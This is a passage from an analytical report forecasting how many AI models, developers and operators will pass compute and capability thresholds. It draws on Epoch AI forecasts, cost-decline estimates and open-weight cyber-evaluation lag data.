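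Kumar and Manning set the size of the largest run through the "largest model share", its fraction of all the training compute spent on that year's models. At most two developers can train at that scale if the largest run takes 50%, and at most twenty if it takes 5%. GPT-3 took about 46% in 2020, while Google's Minerva took 15% in 2022. Kumar and Manning sampled values between 5% and 50%, favouring the lower end because they expected more developers to join the leaders.

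The limits of two and twenty assume that each developer makes only one run of that size. They also treat the year's training total as fixed, although a developer could move chips from serving customers to training. In Epoch AI's median scenario, all the year's models together use about five times as much compute as the largest run, so the largest model's share is about 20% and there is enough compute for about five developers to each make a run that size.

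The share also has a strong effect on the number of models near the frontier. Call it s, and the year's total training compute C. With k at 1, the models within a factor of ten of the leader have 0.9C to divide among them. The largest of them uses sC and a typical one, taking the geometric mean of the band's limits, uses sC/√10. The number of models in the band is therefore about

0.9C ÷ (sC/√10) ≈ 2.85/s

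which gives about 6 models when the share is 50% and 57 when it is 5%.

Kumar and Manning's medians, with 90% intervals in brackets, are:

| End of year | Total above 10^25 FLOP | Total above 10^26 FLOP | Total above 10^27 FLOP | New that year, within a factor of ten of the largest run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 45 (32–64) | 7 (3–11) | 0 (0–0) | 14 (7–25) |
| 2026 | 77 (51–119) | 24 (12–38) | 2 (0–5) | 15 (6–29) |
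| 2027 | 117 (76–201) | 47 (27–81) | 10 (1–20) | 16 (7–31) |
| 2028 | 165 (103–306) | 81 (45–148) | 27 (9–56) | 15 (7–35) |

For models above 10^26 FLOP, the two forecasts are close at the end of 2026, with medians of 24 and about 30. A year later they are further apart, at 47 and about 80.

### Fixed and relative thresholds

The last column of the table uses a relative threshold, which moves with the largest run. The median in that column barely changes because total compute C cancels out of the formula, so the number of models near the leader depends on how developers divide the compute, not on how much there is. At a share of 16%, the middle of Kumar and Manning's range on a logarithmic scale, the formula gives 18 models, close to their result.

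More new models pass a fixed threshold every year. When k is 1, each tenfold band of training compute contains about the same number of models, because a band with a tenth of the total compute also has models a tenth of the size. The number of new models above the threshold each year therefore depends on how many bands the threshold is below the leading model. With compute growing 4.1-fold a year, the leading model moves up by about 0.6 of a band annually. If a band holds 15 models, the number of new models above the threshold should rise by about 9 a year. In Kumar and Manning's medians for 10^25 FLOP, that number rises from 22 in 2025 to 32, 40 and 48 in the following three years. The total number of models above the threshold therefore grows faster each year, but not exponentially.

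Whether to use a relative or a fixed threshold depends on the purpose. In *Training Compute Thresholds*, a study for the European Commission's research service, Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025) recommend using compute to identify the 10 to 20 most advanced models, which amounts to a relative threshold. Counting the actors with a specific dangerous capability requires a fixed threshold.

### How the forecasts have held up

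Epoch AI tested its method by giving it data only up to a cutoff year and comparing its forecast for 2024 with the actual number of new models. The forecast was off by an average of 5 models across the four highest thresholds with a 2022 cutoff, and by 8.5 with a 2019 cutoff, before GPT-3. These results are respectable, but an error of 5 isn't small when developers announced only about two models a month above 10^25 FLOP in 2024, according to Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models*. The test also extended the trend in training compute directly, so it did not check the assumptions about investment.

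Kumar and Manning's check is weaker. They fitted their method to data from 2017 to 2023, then compared its output with the observed counts for 2020 to 2023. Every count fell within the 90% interval, but this shows only that the method can reproduce years it was fitted to. Some of the intervals are also very wide. For models above 10^23 FLOP by the end of 2023, the interval ran from 36 to 128 and the actual count was 54. The relative count varied more than forecast, with 7 models in 2020, 19 in 2021, 16 in 2022 and 11 in 2023.

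Around June 2025, Epoch AI listed 33 models that it believed had been trained with at least 10^25 FLOP. Two more a month would have brought the total to about 45 at the end of that year, the same as Kumar and Manning's median forecast. In *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (April 2026), Bertuzzi expected tens of models to pass 10^25 FLOP in the following months. Kumar and Manning's median forecasts add 32 during 2026.

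Growth at the very top has been slower, at least in public. Only Grok-3 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 exceeded 10^26 FLOP on the June 2025 list, and Epoch AI labelled its figure for Claude speculative. Epoch AI's median scenario had models above 10^27 FLOP appearing in early 2026, about a year after the first one above 10^26. In September 2026 it still listed Grok 4 as the largest known run, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, barely more than Grok-3. If there are no models above 10^27 at the end of 2026, that would be within Kumar and Manning's interval but below their median of two.

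Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, an article from autumn 2025, gives two reasons for the pause. One was a shortage of chips. Josh You of Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI had about 500,000 chips at the start of 2025, and that a run of 10^27 FLOP would have occupied around half of them for three months. The other was that developers had found a cheaper way to improve models, by training them to reason after pre-training. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* attributes GPT-5's smaller final run to this change, although OpenAI's total development compute probably rose. Josh You did not expect another pre-training run of 10^27 FLOP until 2027.

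The chip shortage no longer rules out a training run above 10^27 FLOP. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, puts the largest known data centre, Colossus 2, at 1.5 million H100-equivalents. At 40% of peak performance, it could perform about 5 × 10^27 FLOP in 100 days. According to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have stopped disclosing the size, amount of training data and training time of several of their most compute-intensive models. Larger models may therefore exist without appearing in the records, so the lack of a known run above 10^27 FLOP is weak evidence that nobody has made one.

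### From models to developers

Neither forecast counts developers, and Epoch AI named this as a priority for future work. Its June 2025 list allows a rough conversion. The 33 models came from 12 developers:

| Developer | Models at or above 10^25 FLOP |
|---|---|
| OpenAI | 8 |
| Google | 6 |
| Anthropic | 5 |
| Inflection AI, Meta, Mistral AI, xAI, Zhipu AI | 2 each |
| Aramco, ByteDance, Huawei, Nvidia | 1 each |

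If M is the number of models and r is the average number of models per developer, the number of developers is M/r. This list has 33 models from 12 developers, so r is 2.75. At that ratio, Kumar and Manning's median of 77 models at the end of 2026 implies 28 developers.

The number of developers depends heavily on who releases the additional models. If the original 12 developers released all 44, there would still be 12 developers, averaging more than six models each. If a different newcomer released each one, there would be 56. Recent releases are closer to the first case. Stanford HAI counted 95 notable models in 2025, and OpenAI (19), Google (12), Alibaba (11) and Anthropic (7) produced just over half of them. The 20 organisations it lists averaged 4.5 models each in that year alone. This average includes models well below 10^25 FLOP and counts joint projects once for each partner, but it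 is a reasonable higher value for r.

| Forecast (median) | Models | Developers if r = 4.5 | Developers if r = 2.75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Above 10^25, end of 2026 (Kumar and Manning) | 77 | 17 | 28 |
| Above 10^26, end of 2026 (Kumar and Manning) | 24 | 5 | 9 |
| Above 10^25, end of 2028 (Kumar and Manning) | 165 | 37 | 60 |
| Above 10^26, end of 2028 (Kumar and Manning) | 81 | 18 | 29 |
| Above 10^26, start of 2030 (Epoch AI) | 235 | 52 | 85 |

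The later rows are probably too high for the number of models forecast, because r rises as established developers keep releasing models. Applying the same ratios to the 14 to 16 new models a year near the frontier gives three to six developers. In June 2025, six models with numerical estimates of training compute were within a factor of ten of Grok-3, and they came from five developers: xAI, Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and Google.

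These counts include every developer that has ever passed the threshold, and some have since lost the ability to do so. Inflection AI, for example, has two models on the list but lost most of its staff to Microsoft. The counts also include any followers that trained models this large, so they may be higher than the number of builders.

### Models that the data miss

Epoch AI looks for large models by checking leaderboards and Hugging Face, and by searching the web in 15 languages besides English (Rahman, Owen and You, *Tracking large-scale AI models*, 2024). Searches in Chinese turned up many models that its staff had not known about. Rahman and colleagues acknowledged that laboratories may also build large models without announcing them, and said they did not know how many had. Even public models enter the data late, because developers announce models some time after training them and citations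 take years to accumulate. This delay may partly explain why Stanford HAI found fewer notable models in 2025 than in 2024, although Epoch AI's median scenario has the number growing by 18% a year.

Many public models lack a compute estimate. In April 2024 Rahman and colleagues listed 81 models with confirmed training compute above 10^23 FLOP and another 86 that might have passed it. Eight of the 33 models on Epoch AI's list of those above 10^25 FLOP have no numerical estimate. Epoch AI included them because of their performance and their developers' resources, and it could not confidently rule out that another 22 models had also passed the threshold. When a developer publishes too little, Epoch AI often infers a language model's compute from its benchmark scores. For models whose compute it knew, this method was off by a factor of 2.2 on average. Its figure for DeepSeek-V2 was 4.6 times too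 high, probably because DeepSeek trained unusually efficiently. Twelve of the 33 models have estimates no more than 2.2 times the threshold, although some of these estimates rest on published details and are more reliable.

Both forecasts leave out most smaller models, and the omission grows as the largest training runs get larger. In May 2025 Epoch AI knew of at least 324 models that had probably used more than 10^23 FLOP, a threshold then more than three orders of magnitude below the largest run. Of these, 156 were notable, and only 84 of the notable models had a compute estimate, so a forecast based on those 84 would miss about three-quarters of the models. If the forecasts are right, the 10^25 threshold will also be two or more orders of magnitude below the largest run by 2028. Kumar and Manning tested a version that gives smaller models more of the compute, with k between 0.5 and 0.7.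 Their median for models above 10^25 FLOP at the end of 2028 rose from 165 to 359. Smaller developers are likely to account for many of the missing models, which would offset some of the overestimate that comes from converting model counts to developer counts.

Post-trained variants affect the number of models more than the number of actors. Epoch AI's forecast counts DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1 as one model, because DeepSeek made R1 by further training V3. But the June 2025 list has separate entries for OpenAI's o1 and o3, although Epoch AI thought it likely that OpenAI had built both on an existing frontier model. Merging such entries lowers the model count and r, but not the number of developers. A variant matters more when a different organisation makes it. A company that downloads a model and trains it further may gain a new dangerous ability, but neither forecast would count it.

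### Compute as a measure of ability

Even an exact count of models above 10^26 FLOP would be only a rough measure of how many models are dangerous. Erben and colleagues conclude that the link between pre-training compute and capability has weakened. Models such as OpenAI's o1 gain ability by using more compute when they answer a question. Developers also train on data that other models have generated, and the compute used to generate those data may not be counted in the new model's total. Frequent updates make it hard to say where one model ends and the next begins. Stanford HAI reports that OLMo 3.1 Think 32B, from the non-profit Allen Institute for AI, achieves results comparable to Grok 4's on several benchmarks with nearly 90 times fewer parameters.

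Epoch AI also left better training methods out of its forecast, although it cites estimates that put the gain from them at 1.8-fold to 5.3-fold a year. The number of developers past a fixed capability threshold should therefore grow faster than the number past a fixed training-compute threshold.

The June 2025 list already shows the mismatch. It includes Aramco, the Saudi oil company, for a model at 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP, but neither DeepSeek nor Alibaba. Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B fell just short at 7.9 × 10^24 FLOP, two months before its Qwen models led the open-weight rankings.

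## How the cost of a fixed capability falls

Developers need less compute every year to reach a given capability, because they find better training methods and better data. Each unit of compute also gets cheaper as chips improve. If the compute required falls by a factor s each year and its price by a factor h, the cost of the training run falls by

g = s × h

In an early example from Pilz and colleagues, training a program to classify photographs with 93% accuracy on ImageNet, a standard test, cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021, so g was nearly 4. For today's language models, h is fairly well known, but *The Closing Window* (2026) cites estimates of s ranging from 3 to 60.

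### Better algorithms and better data

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, put 179 models on one capability scale, using 1,324 scores from 38 benchmarks. They then fitted the equation

C = k ln F + b

where C is a model's capability, F is its training compute, k is the effect of extra compute and b is the quality of the algorithms and data. When b rises by Δb in a year, the compute needed for a fixed C falls by a factor of exp(Δb/k). Among frontier models, b rose by 0.297 a year. To estimate k, they used three generations of Meta's Llama models, because the models within a generation shared a training recipe and differed mainly in scale. The average was 0.168, so s is exp(0.297/0.168), or about 6.

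Small errors in k change s a great deal. The Llama 2 models alone give a k of 0.20 and an s of 4, while the Llama 3.1 models give a k of 0.12 and an s of 20. With statistical error included, s could be anywhere from 1 to 50.

A newcomer may do better by copying the most efficient developers. In MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), Aaron Scher drew a line for each capability level through the models that had reached it with the least compute so far. A weighted average of the slopes gave an s of 60, and the median gave 16. Scher forecast 20 for the following year. Each line depends on only a few models, so the results can be absurd. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* points out that GPT-5 matched Grok 4 about a month later with roughly a fifth of the compute, which implies an annual rate of 5^12, or 244 million. Epoch AI's best guess,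 in February 2026, was 10.

Other methods give much lower figures. Gundlach's *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress* held data and model size fixed and found an s of only 1.6. *The Price of Progress* (2025) covers the cost of running models, which matters more to operators than to builders. It found that the price of a given benchmark score fell 5- to 10-fold a year, and that better algorithms accounted for about 3-fold of that. Tadepalli's *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) combined an estimate of this kind with three for training and arrived at 2.5.

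| Source | What falls | Factor per year | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gundlach | Training compute, with data and model size fixed | 1.6 | not given |
| Tadepalli | Mainly the compute needed to run a model | 2.5 | 1.5–7.5 |
| *The Price of Progress* | Cost of running open models, net of cheaper chips | 3 | not given |
| Ho and colleagues | Training compute, frontier models | 6 | 1–50 |
| Epoch AI | Training compute, including post-training | 10 | 2–50 |
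| MIRI | Training compute, most efficient models | 20 | 2–200 |

The higher figures are hard to reconcile with how little model designs have changed. GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3 came out almost six years apart, so an s of 10 implies a millionfold gain in efficiency between two fairly similar networks. Epoch AI suggests that much of the gain came from better data. Developers used to train on raw web pages and now filter them heavily, add text written by other models and target the tasks they care about.

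Another explanation is that some improvements help large models more than small ones. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) compares the transformer with the LSTM, an older type of network. The transformer was about 6 times as efficient at 10^15 FLOP and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10^16. Extrapolating the trend to 10^23 FLOP gives a gain of over 20,000 times, but the experiments stopped five orders of magnitude below that scale. If the trend holds, much of the measured progress came from using a few old ideas at larger scale. The cost of modest capabilities would then have fallen more slowly than the headline rates suggest, and progress would slow if training runs stopped growing.

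### How much of the progress newcomers can use

A newcomer benefits only from methods it knows about. Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, analysed 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025 and separated gains that all developers shared from those specific to one company. Shared progress cut the compute needed for a given score by a factor of 7.5 between the first and last of their three periods, or by a factor of roughly 3.5 a year. Almost all of that gain had arrived by the middle period, which ended in June 2024.

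Developers also differed greatly in how efficiently they used compute. Microsoft was about 60 times as efficient as a typical small developer, and DeepSeek 2.3 times. Some of this advantage may come from distillation, because Mertens and colleagues include the use of teacher models in a company's secret sauce. Efficiency varied within companies too, with a model at the 90th percentile using compute 41 times as efficiently as one at the 10th. An organisation that can afford only one training run therefore takes a considerable risk of producing an inefficient model.

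This study leaves out reasoning models, and its compute figures for many closed models are outside guesses. Still, 3.5 is probably a better guide to what an outsider can expect than MIRI's 20, which applies to the most efficient developers.

### Cheaper chips

The average dollar spent on AI chips bought 49% more performance each year between 2023 and 2025, according to Epoch AI, with a 90% interval of 36% to 66%. That makes h about 1.5. Performance per dollar rose only 6% a year until mid-2024, then roughly doubled each year as buyers moved to Nvidia's Blackwell chips.

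Few developers get exactly this rate. Google designs its own chips and pays close to what they cost to make, so in late 2025 a dollar spent on its v6e chip bought about two and a half times the performance of a dollar spent on Nvidia's GB300. Companies that rent chips have done worse than buyers. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* (2026) reports that the hourly price of an H100 on a one-year contract rose from $1.70 in October 2025 to $2.35 in March 2026. EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) reports that a different index, based on actual transactions, was at $2.74 by mid-October 2026. If the two indices are comparable, h for someone renting H100s was about 0.6 over that year, and an s of 3 would have cut the cost of training by a factor of only 1.9. The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* suggests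 the shortage may be easing.

### Checking the thousandfold estimate

*Future-Proofing Frontier AI Regulation* (2024), Paul Scharre's report for the Center for a New American Security, contains an influential forecast of g. It estimates that the cost of training a model to any given capability falls about a thousandfold in five years, a g of 4. The report puts the doubling time of algorithmic efficiency at eight to nine months, an s of about 2.7, which leaves a factor of about 1.5 for hardware.

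The hardware part has held up well. The software part is within the range of 2 to 6 that Bengio and colleagues take from a 2024 study, but lower than most newer estimates for training. Mertens and colleagues found that, among major developers, the compute needed to score 15% on MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning, fell 50-fold within just over two years. That is at least sixfold a year, although 15% is a modest score and the comparison uses the most efficient model available at each date.

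Because the gains compound, the fall in cost over five years depends heavily on s. With h at 1.5, the cost falls about 240-fold if s is 2, about 1,800-fold if it is 3 and about 59,000-fold if it is 6. A thousandfold fall is a reasonable estimate for an outsider who relies on shared methods, but too low for the best developers if recent trends continue. Less than three years have passed since Scharre wrote, so nobody can yet check the full forecast.

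Scharre also expected export controls to slow the spread without stopping it. Developers in China, limited to older chips, might pay ten times as much for training by 2027. But as long as better algorithms remained widely available, they would still match former frontier models within two to three years.

### More actors past the threshold, and leaders further ahead

Falling costs let more actors reach a fixed capability (the access effect) and also let the leaders move further ahead (the performance effect). *Social and Governance Implications of Improved Data Efficiency* (2020) introduced both terms to describe what happens when models need less data.

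The leaders also spend more every year. Epoch AI estimates that the cost of training frontier models grows 3.5-fold a year and their training compute 5-fold. If software efficiency triples every year for everyone (s = 3), the leader's effective compute, meaning its compute multiplied by the gain in efficiency, grows 15-fold a year. A company with a constant budget gains only from better software and cheaper chips, so its effective compute grows about 4.5-fold.

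If that company starts with a tenth of the leader's compute, it reaches the leader's starting level after about 18 months. It is then the second actor to pass the original threshold, but over the same period the leader's advantage in effective compute has grown from tenfold to more than sixtyfold.

Some dangerous capabilities may never need a frontier budget. Pilz and colleagues note that AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, took only about 10^20 FLOP to train, a thousandth of what OpenAI used for GPT-3. If a specialised biological model at that scale were dangerous, many laboratories could afford to train one from the start.

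### A simple model of entry

To convert falling costs into a number of actors, a forecaster needs to know how many organisations have budgets just below the current cost. Suppose that the number able to spend at least B on a model is

N(B) = cB^(−a)

where c and a are constants. A larger a means that the number of organisations rises more steeply as the required budget falls. If the threshold costs B₀ today and B₀g^(−t) after t years, the number of capable organisations is

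N(t) = c(B₀g^(−t))^(−a) = N(0)g^(at)

so it grows by a factor of g^a each year. With five organisations today, a g of 3 and an a of 0.7, the annual factor is 3^0.7, or 2.16. That gives about 11 organisations after one year and 23 after two.

| Annual fall in cost (g) | After two years, a = 0.4 | After two years, a = 0.7 | After two years, a = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 9 | 13 | 20 |
| 3 | 12 | 23 | 45 |
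| 4.5 | 17 | 41 | 101 |
| 9 | 29 | 108 | 405 |

If h is 1.5, the last three rows correspond to s values of 2, 3 and 6. The table assumes constant budgets. If every organisation's budget also grew by half each year, a g of 3 would have the same effect as a g of 4.5 does with constant budgets.

The value of a matters about as much as g, but there is far less evidence about it. In principle, an analyst could measure it easily by ranking every organisation by the most it could spend on a model, then plotting rank against budget with both on logarithmic scales. The downward slope is a. Two points give a rough figure. If 5 organisations can spend $1 billion and 25 can spend $100 million, a is log₁₀(25/5), or about 0.7.

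Nobody has published such a list. Figures exist for a few leaders. Anthropic, for example, spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. The organisations that matter most here are much smaller, and many have never trained a large model. An analyst would have to estimate their budgets from company accounts, chip purchases, cloud contracts and government spending plans.

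Records of past training runs give a rough substitute. Epoch AI's June 2025 list had 12 developers with models above 10^25 FLOP, two of which also had models above 10^26, so a was log₁₀(12/2), or 0.78. A third developer above 10^26 would have lowered it to 0.60.

Kumar and Manning's formula for dividing up training compute, A(m) = m^k, implies a lower value of a. When k is below 1, the number of models larger than a fraction m of the largest run rises roughly as m^(−(1−k)) as m falls, so a = 1 − k. Their alternative values for k, 0.5 to 0.7, imply an a of 0.3 to 0.5. With k at 1, their central case, growth is linear instead of exponential. But these data leave out organisations that could afford to train a model and chose not to, so a is probably higher when they are counted. A range of 0.4 to 0.8 seems reasonable, and the exponential growth in the table should not continue for many years.

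### Costs that the model leaves out

The final training run is only part of the cost of building a model. The leading laboratories spend most of their compute budgets on experiments, according to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026). The Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu AI also spend much more on experiments than on final runs, even though they can learn from what the leaders have done.

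Staff and data are also expensive. Junior researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic earn around $350,000 a year, compared with $100,000 to $200,000 at DeepSeek. Epoch AI adds that OpenAI and Anthropic each spend billions on data, including simulated tasks, called environments, that models practise on during reinforcement learning. Surge AI, which supplies training data, had over $1 billion in revenue.

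Better algorithms and cheaper chips cut the cost of experiments but do little to reduce salaries. Suppose that reaching a threshold costs $200 million for the final run, $400 million for experiments and $300 million for staff and data. If compute costs fall by a factor of 3 each year and staff and data costs stay constant, the total falls from $900 million to $500 million after one year and $367 million after two. With a at 0.7, five capable organisations become about 8 after one year and 9 after two, compared with 11 and 23 if the whole cost fell by a factor of 3 each year. The number cannot exceed 11 while staff and data cost $300 million.

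This example is probably too pessimistic about a fixed threshold. MiniMax and Zhipu AI are trying to reach the frontier, where nobody has published what works. An organisation that wants to match a two-year-old model can read about methods that others have already tested, hire people who have used them and download public datasets. The costs of experiments, staff and data should therefore all fall over time, but there are no good estimates of how fast.

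### Keeping up with a tenth of the compute

Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute in 2025 as MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined. Epoch AI examined whether laboratories that spend so much less could compensate by being more efficient.

Developers behind the frontier could try to invent better methods than the leaders. Scarce compute encourages this, and DeepSeek has produced several widely admired techniques. But researchers need compute to test whether an idea still works at large scale, and the leaders have more of it. The leaders also pay more and attract many of the best people. OpenAI and Google developed most of the biggest advances, including the transformer and reasoning models.

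Imitating a system costs less than developing the first one. About seven months after Google DeepMind made AlphaFold 2 public, a small academic team completed a similar system, RoseTTAFold, knowing only the broad outline of the design. RoseTTAFold scored 80% on a measure of accuracy, compared with 90% for AlphaFold 2, and took about half as much compute to train. Several laboratories also produced reasoning models within months of OpenAI's o1. But an imitator has to work out the details and then train a model, which might take another three months, and the leader keeps advancing in the meantime. Ideas and staff also move from small laboratories to large ones.

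Training on a stronger model's outputs helps more, perhaps cutting the compute needed several-fold, but another laboratory has to build the stronger model first. Epoch AI concludes that the three approaches together probably can't close a tenfold gap at the frontier.

That conclusion is convincing for the frontier, but a fixed threshold is much easier to reach. A laboratory with a tenth of the leader's compute needs to be ten times as efficient as the leader was on first reaching the threshold, not ten times as efficient as the leader is now. At a g of 4.5, that takes about 18 months, even without a larger budget. Secrecy or a shortage of chips or experienced staff could lengthen the delay.

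### Research done by AI

AI systems now do some of the work of improving AI, which could change both g and the gap between laboratories. Epoch AI found that OpenAI researchers' spending on coding agents was doubling roughly every month in autumn 2026. Epoch AI's *AI software progress* reports that contributors to Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, completed very demanding pieces of code on about 8% of working days in mid-2026, up from about 2% a year earlier. Both findings suggest faster work at OpenAI, but neither includes a comparison with smaller rivals.

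The intelligence feedback loop that Korinek and Vipra described would widen the gap. Epoch AI thinks this could happen even if the ratio of compute stays the same, because the leaders can run more copies of the best models. In April 2026, Epoch AI judged the gains to be perhaps noticeable but not yet decisive.

Tadepalli modelled whether AI research could keep accelerating with a fixed number of chips and human researchers. For that to happen, AI would have to take over research tasks quickly enough, and each doubling of cumulative research effort would have to more than double the efficiency of AI systems. In logarithmic terms, efficiency has recently grown by 0.92 a year and research staff by 0.86. The ratio of these rates is 1.07, just above the second condition's threshold of 1, with a 95% interval of 0.45 to 2.52. Both conditions held in 49% of simulations, but Tadepalli warns against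 reading this figure as a probability.

If a leader achieved such an acceleration and kept its methods secret, the frontier would move further ahead while g barely changed for everyone else. If the methods leaked, g would rise for everyone. AI research tools could also help smaller laboratories, because a laboratory that can rent a capable research agent needs fewer of the specialists whose salaries limit entry. How much this helps depends on whether the leaders sell their best agents or keep them for their own research.

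## Open weights and the number of operators

Training costs limit how many organisations can build a model past a threshold. The number of operators, meaning anyone able to run such a model with or without its developer's approval, depends mainly on the best model anyone has published.

### One publisher is enough

Suppose ten developers each hold a model past some threshold. If nine keep their weights private and one publishes, anyone with suitable hardware can become an operator, much as if all ten had published. When each of n developers has the same chance p of publishing, and they decide independently, the chance that at least one publishes is

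1 − (1 − p)^n

If ten developers each have an independent 10% chance of publishing their model's weights, the chance that at least one does is 65%. With twenty developers, it is 88%. Real decisions aren't independent, because a government could forbid every developer in its country to publish, and competition could push several to publish at once.

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) indicates what it would take to slow this process. On 3 December 2026 the best open-weight model was Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose score a closed model had first reached 93 days earlier. For the best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, the gap was 177 days. If every Chinese developer had kept its models private, operators would have been at most about three months further behind.

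Nobody can recall published weights, so the best published capability cannot fall. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, which the Chinese developer Z.ai wrote with the social enterprise Concordia AI, recommends judging each release by its marginal risk, meaning the risk it adds beyond that of the tools people already have. By that standard, the first published model past a capability threshold matters most. Later ones add operators only if they are cheaper or easier to run.

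### How researchers measure the lag

For each major open-weight release, Raschka measures the lag from the first day that a publicly available closed model had an equal or higher score to the day the weights became public. The scores come from an index by Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when Moonshot published its weights on 4 November, and Ergo was 175 days behind on 1 December. Among earlier releases, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B was 71 days behind, Kimi K3 95 and DeepSeek-R1 130.

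After a release, the lag grows by a day every day until someone publishes a better open model. That is why Kimi K3.1 Pro went from 64 days behind to 93 in a month. If each new open leader is L days behind when it comes out, and new leaders arrive R days apart, the average lag over time is

L + R/2

If open models are 60 days behind the frontier at release and a new one comes out every 90 days, operators are 105 days behind on average and 150 days behind just before the next release. Measuring the lag at release therefore gives the lowest figure and makes open models look closer to the frontier than they usually are.

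### General ability

In October 2025 Epoch AI found that the leading open-weight models were an average of three months behind the frontier on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. In May 2026 it put the average lag since January at four months. The score gap was about 7 points in the earlier analysis and 8 in the later one.

The change from three months to four may mean little, because individual scores are uncertain. Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, released in April 2026, scored 151.6, with an interval from 148.4 to 159.3. That interval includes the scores of two OpenAI models released more than eight months apart, GPT-5 (150.0, August 2025) and GPT-5.5 (158.2, April 2026). Errors for different models are probably correlated, though, so a comparison between two models is more reliable than either score alone.

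A lag in months equals the gap in ability divided by the speed at which the frontier moves, so if the frontier speeds up and open models stay four months behind, the gap in ability grows. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) measures this gap with data from the research organisation METR, which estimates the length of task, in human working time, that a model can complete half the time. Open models were about 4.4 months behind on this measure. Closed models were doubling their task length every 5.5 months, so the best closed model could handle tasks 2^(4.4/5.5), or 1.74, times as long as the best open model could. If closed models doubled their task length every three months, the same lag would mean tasks 2.8 times as long.

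In Mozilla's fit, open models also double faster than closed ones, every 3.9 months. If that trend continued, open models would catch up in about 11 months. The gap is unlikely to close that steadily, partly because some open-weight developers train on closed models' outputs and so depend on having a more capable model to copy.

### Ability to attack computer networks

Tests of a dangerous capability are better evidence of how many operators have it than a general index is. The most detailed published tests concern cyberattacks. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from July 2026, puts leading open-weight models four to seven months behind the frontier, down from six to ten months for open models released between January and September 2025.

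AISI used two kinds of test. The first was a set of 70 short tasks, such as finding a flaw in a website or breaking weak encryption. Eighteen needed only a general technical background, 25 needed the skills of someone with one to three years in cybersecurity, 19 needed three to ten years, and 8 needed more. Each model had five attempts per task and could use up to 2.5 million tokens (the fragments of words that models read and write) per attempt. Z.ai's GLM-5.2, published in June 2026, performed about as well at all four levels of difficulty as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, which were four months older. DeepSeek V4-Pro matched a closed model five months older.

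AISI also ran the models on cyber ranges. One, "The Last Ones", simulates a company network with about 20 machines, and attacking it takes 32 steps that would occupy a human expert for roughly 20 hours. Over ten runs of up to 100 million tokens each, GLM-5.2 got about as far as Claude Opus 4.5, released a little under seven months earlier. It kept pace with the newer Opus 4.6 until step 11, then stalled. AISI could not tell whether GLM-5.2 lacked the hacking skill for the next step or the ability to carry out a long plan. DeepSeek V4-Pro did worse than a closed model seven months older that had not been at the frontier. AISI gives the range results less weight than the short tasks because it had fewer ranges.

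The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) similarly judged that GLM-5.2 probably had the highest cyber capabilities of any open-weight model at its release but was still significantly weaker than the best closed American models.

Moonshot's Kimi K3, released in July, shows how far general and cyber ability can diverge. It was only 95 days behind on the index Raschka used. But in a joint evaluation by the British and American institutes, published by CAISI's parent agency NIST, it reached step 17 of "The Last Ones" on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the best American models. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that distillation may explain the difference.

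By November the open-weight models had improved, and Kimi K3.1 Pro matched Claude Mythos 5 on AISI's three new ranges, which had stronger security measures (Faisal, 2026, *Open-Weight Kimi K3.1 Pro Matches Claude Mythos 5 in UK Cyber Tests*). The first range was a small company network with up-to-date antivirus software, and the model started inside it. Kimi completed all 23 steps in 3 of 10 attempts and Mythos 5 in 2 of 10. On a harder version, where the model started outside the network without any passwords, Kimi succeeded once in ten attempts and Mythos 5 never did. With so few attempts, Kimi's 3 out of 10 is compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 7% to 65%, so the tests could easily have missed a modest difference between the two models.

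The hardest range had no deliberate weakness, and both models failed all 12 of their attempts on it. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra models solved it in every run they completed. Yet Franzen (2026) reports in *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership* that Kimi K3.1 Pro scored higher than GPT-6 Astra on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index at launch. A forecaster using only this general index would have concluded that operators already had GPT-6 Astra's abilities.

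### Why the estimates differ

Epoch AI's cyber index gives the longest recent lag between open-weight and closed models. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* found in October 2026 that GLM-5.3, then the best open-weight model on the index, matched the best closed models from six to seven months earlier. Another study measured models by how long the tasks they can complete would take a security professional. It put the older GLM-5 5.7 months behind, according to 4o4-ai's *Import AI 452*.

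| Source | What it measures | Open-weight model | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, October 2025 | General ability | Average of leaders | 3 months |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General ability | Average of leaders | 4 months |
| Mozilla, September 2026 | Length of tasks | Trend across models | 4.4 months |
| Raschka, December 2026 | General ability | Kimi K3.1 Pro | 64 days at release |
| Raschka, December 2026 | General ability | Amazon Ergo | 175 days at release |
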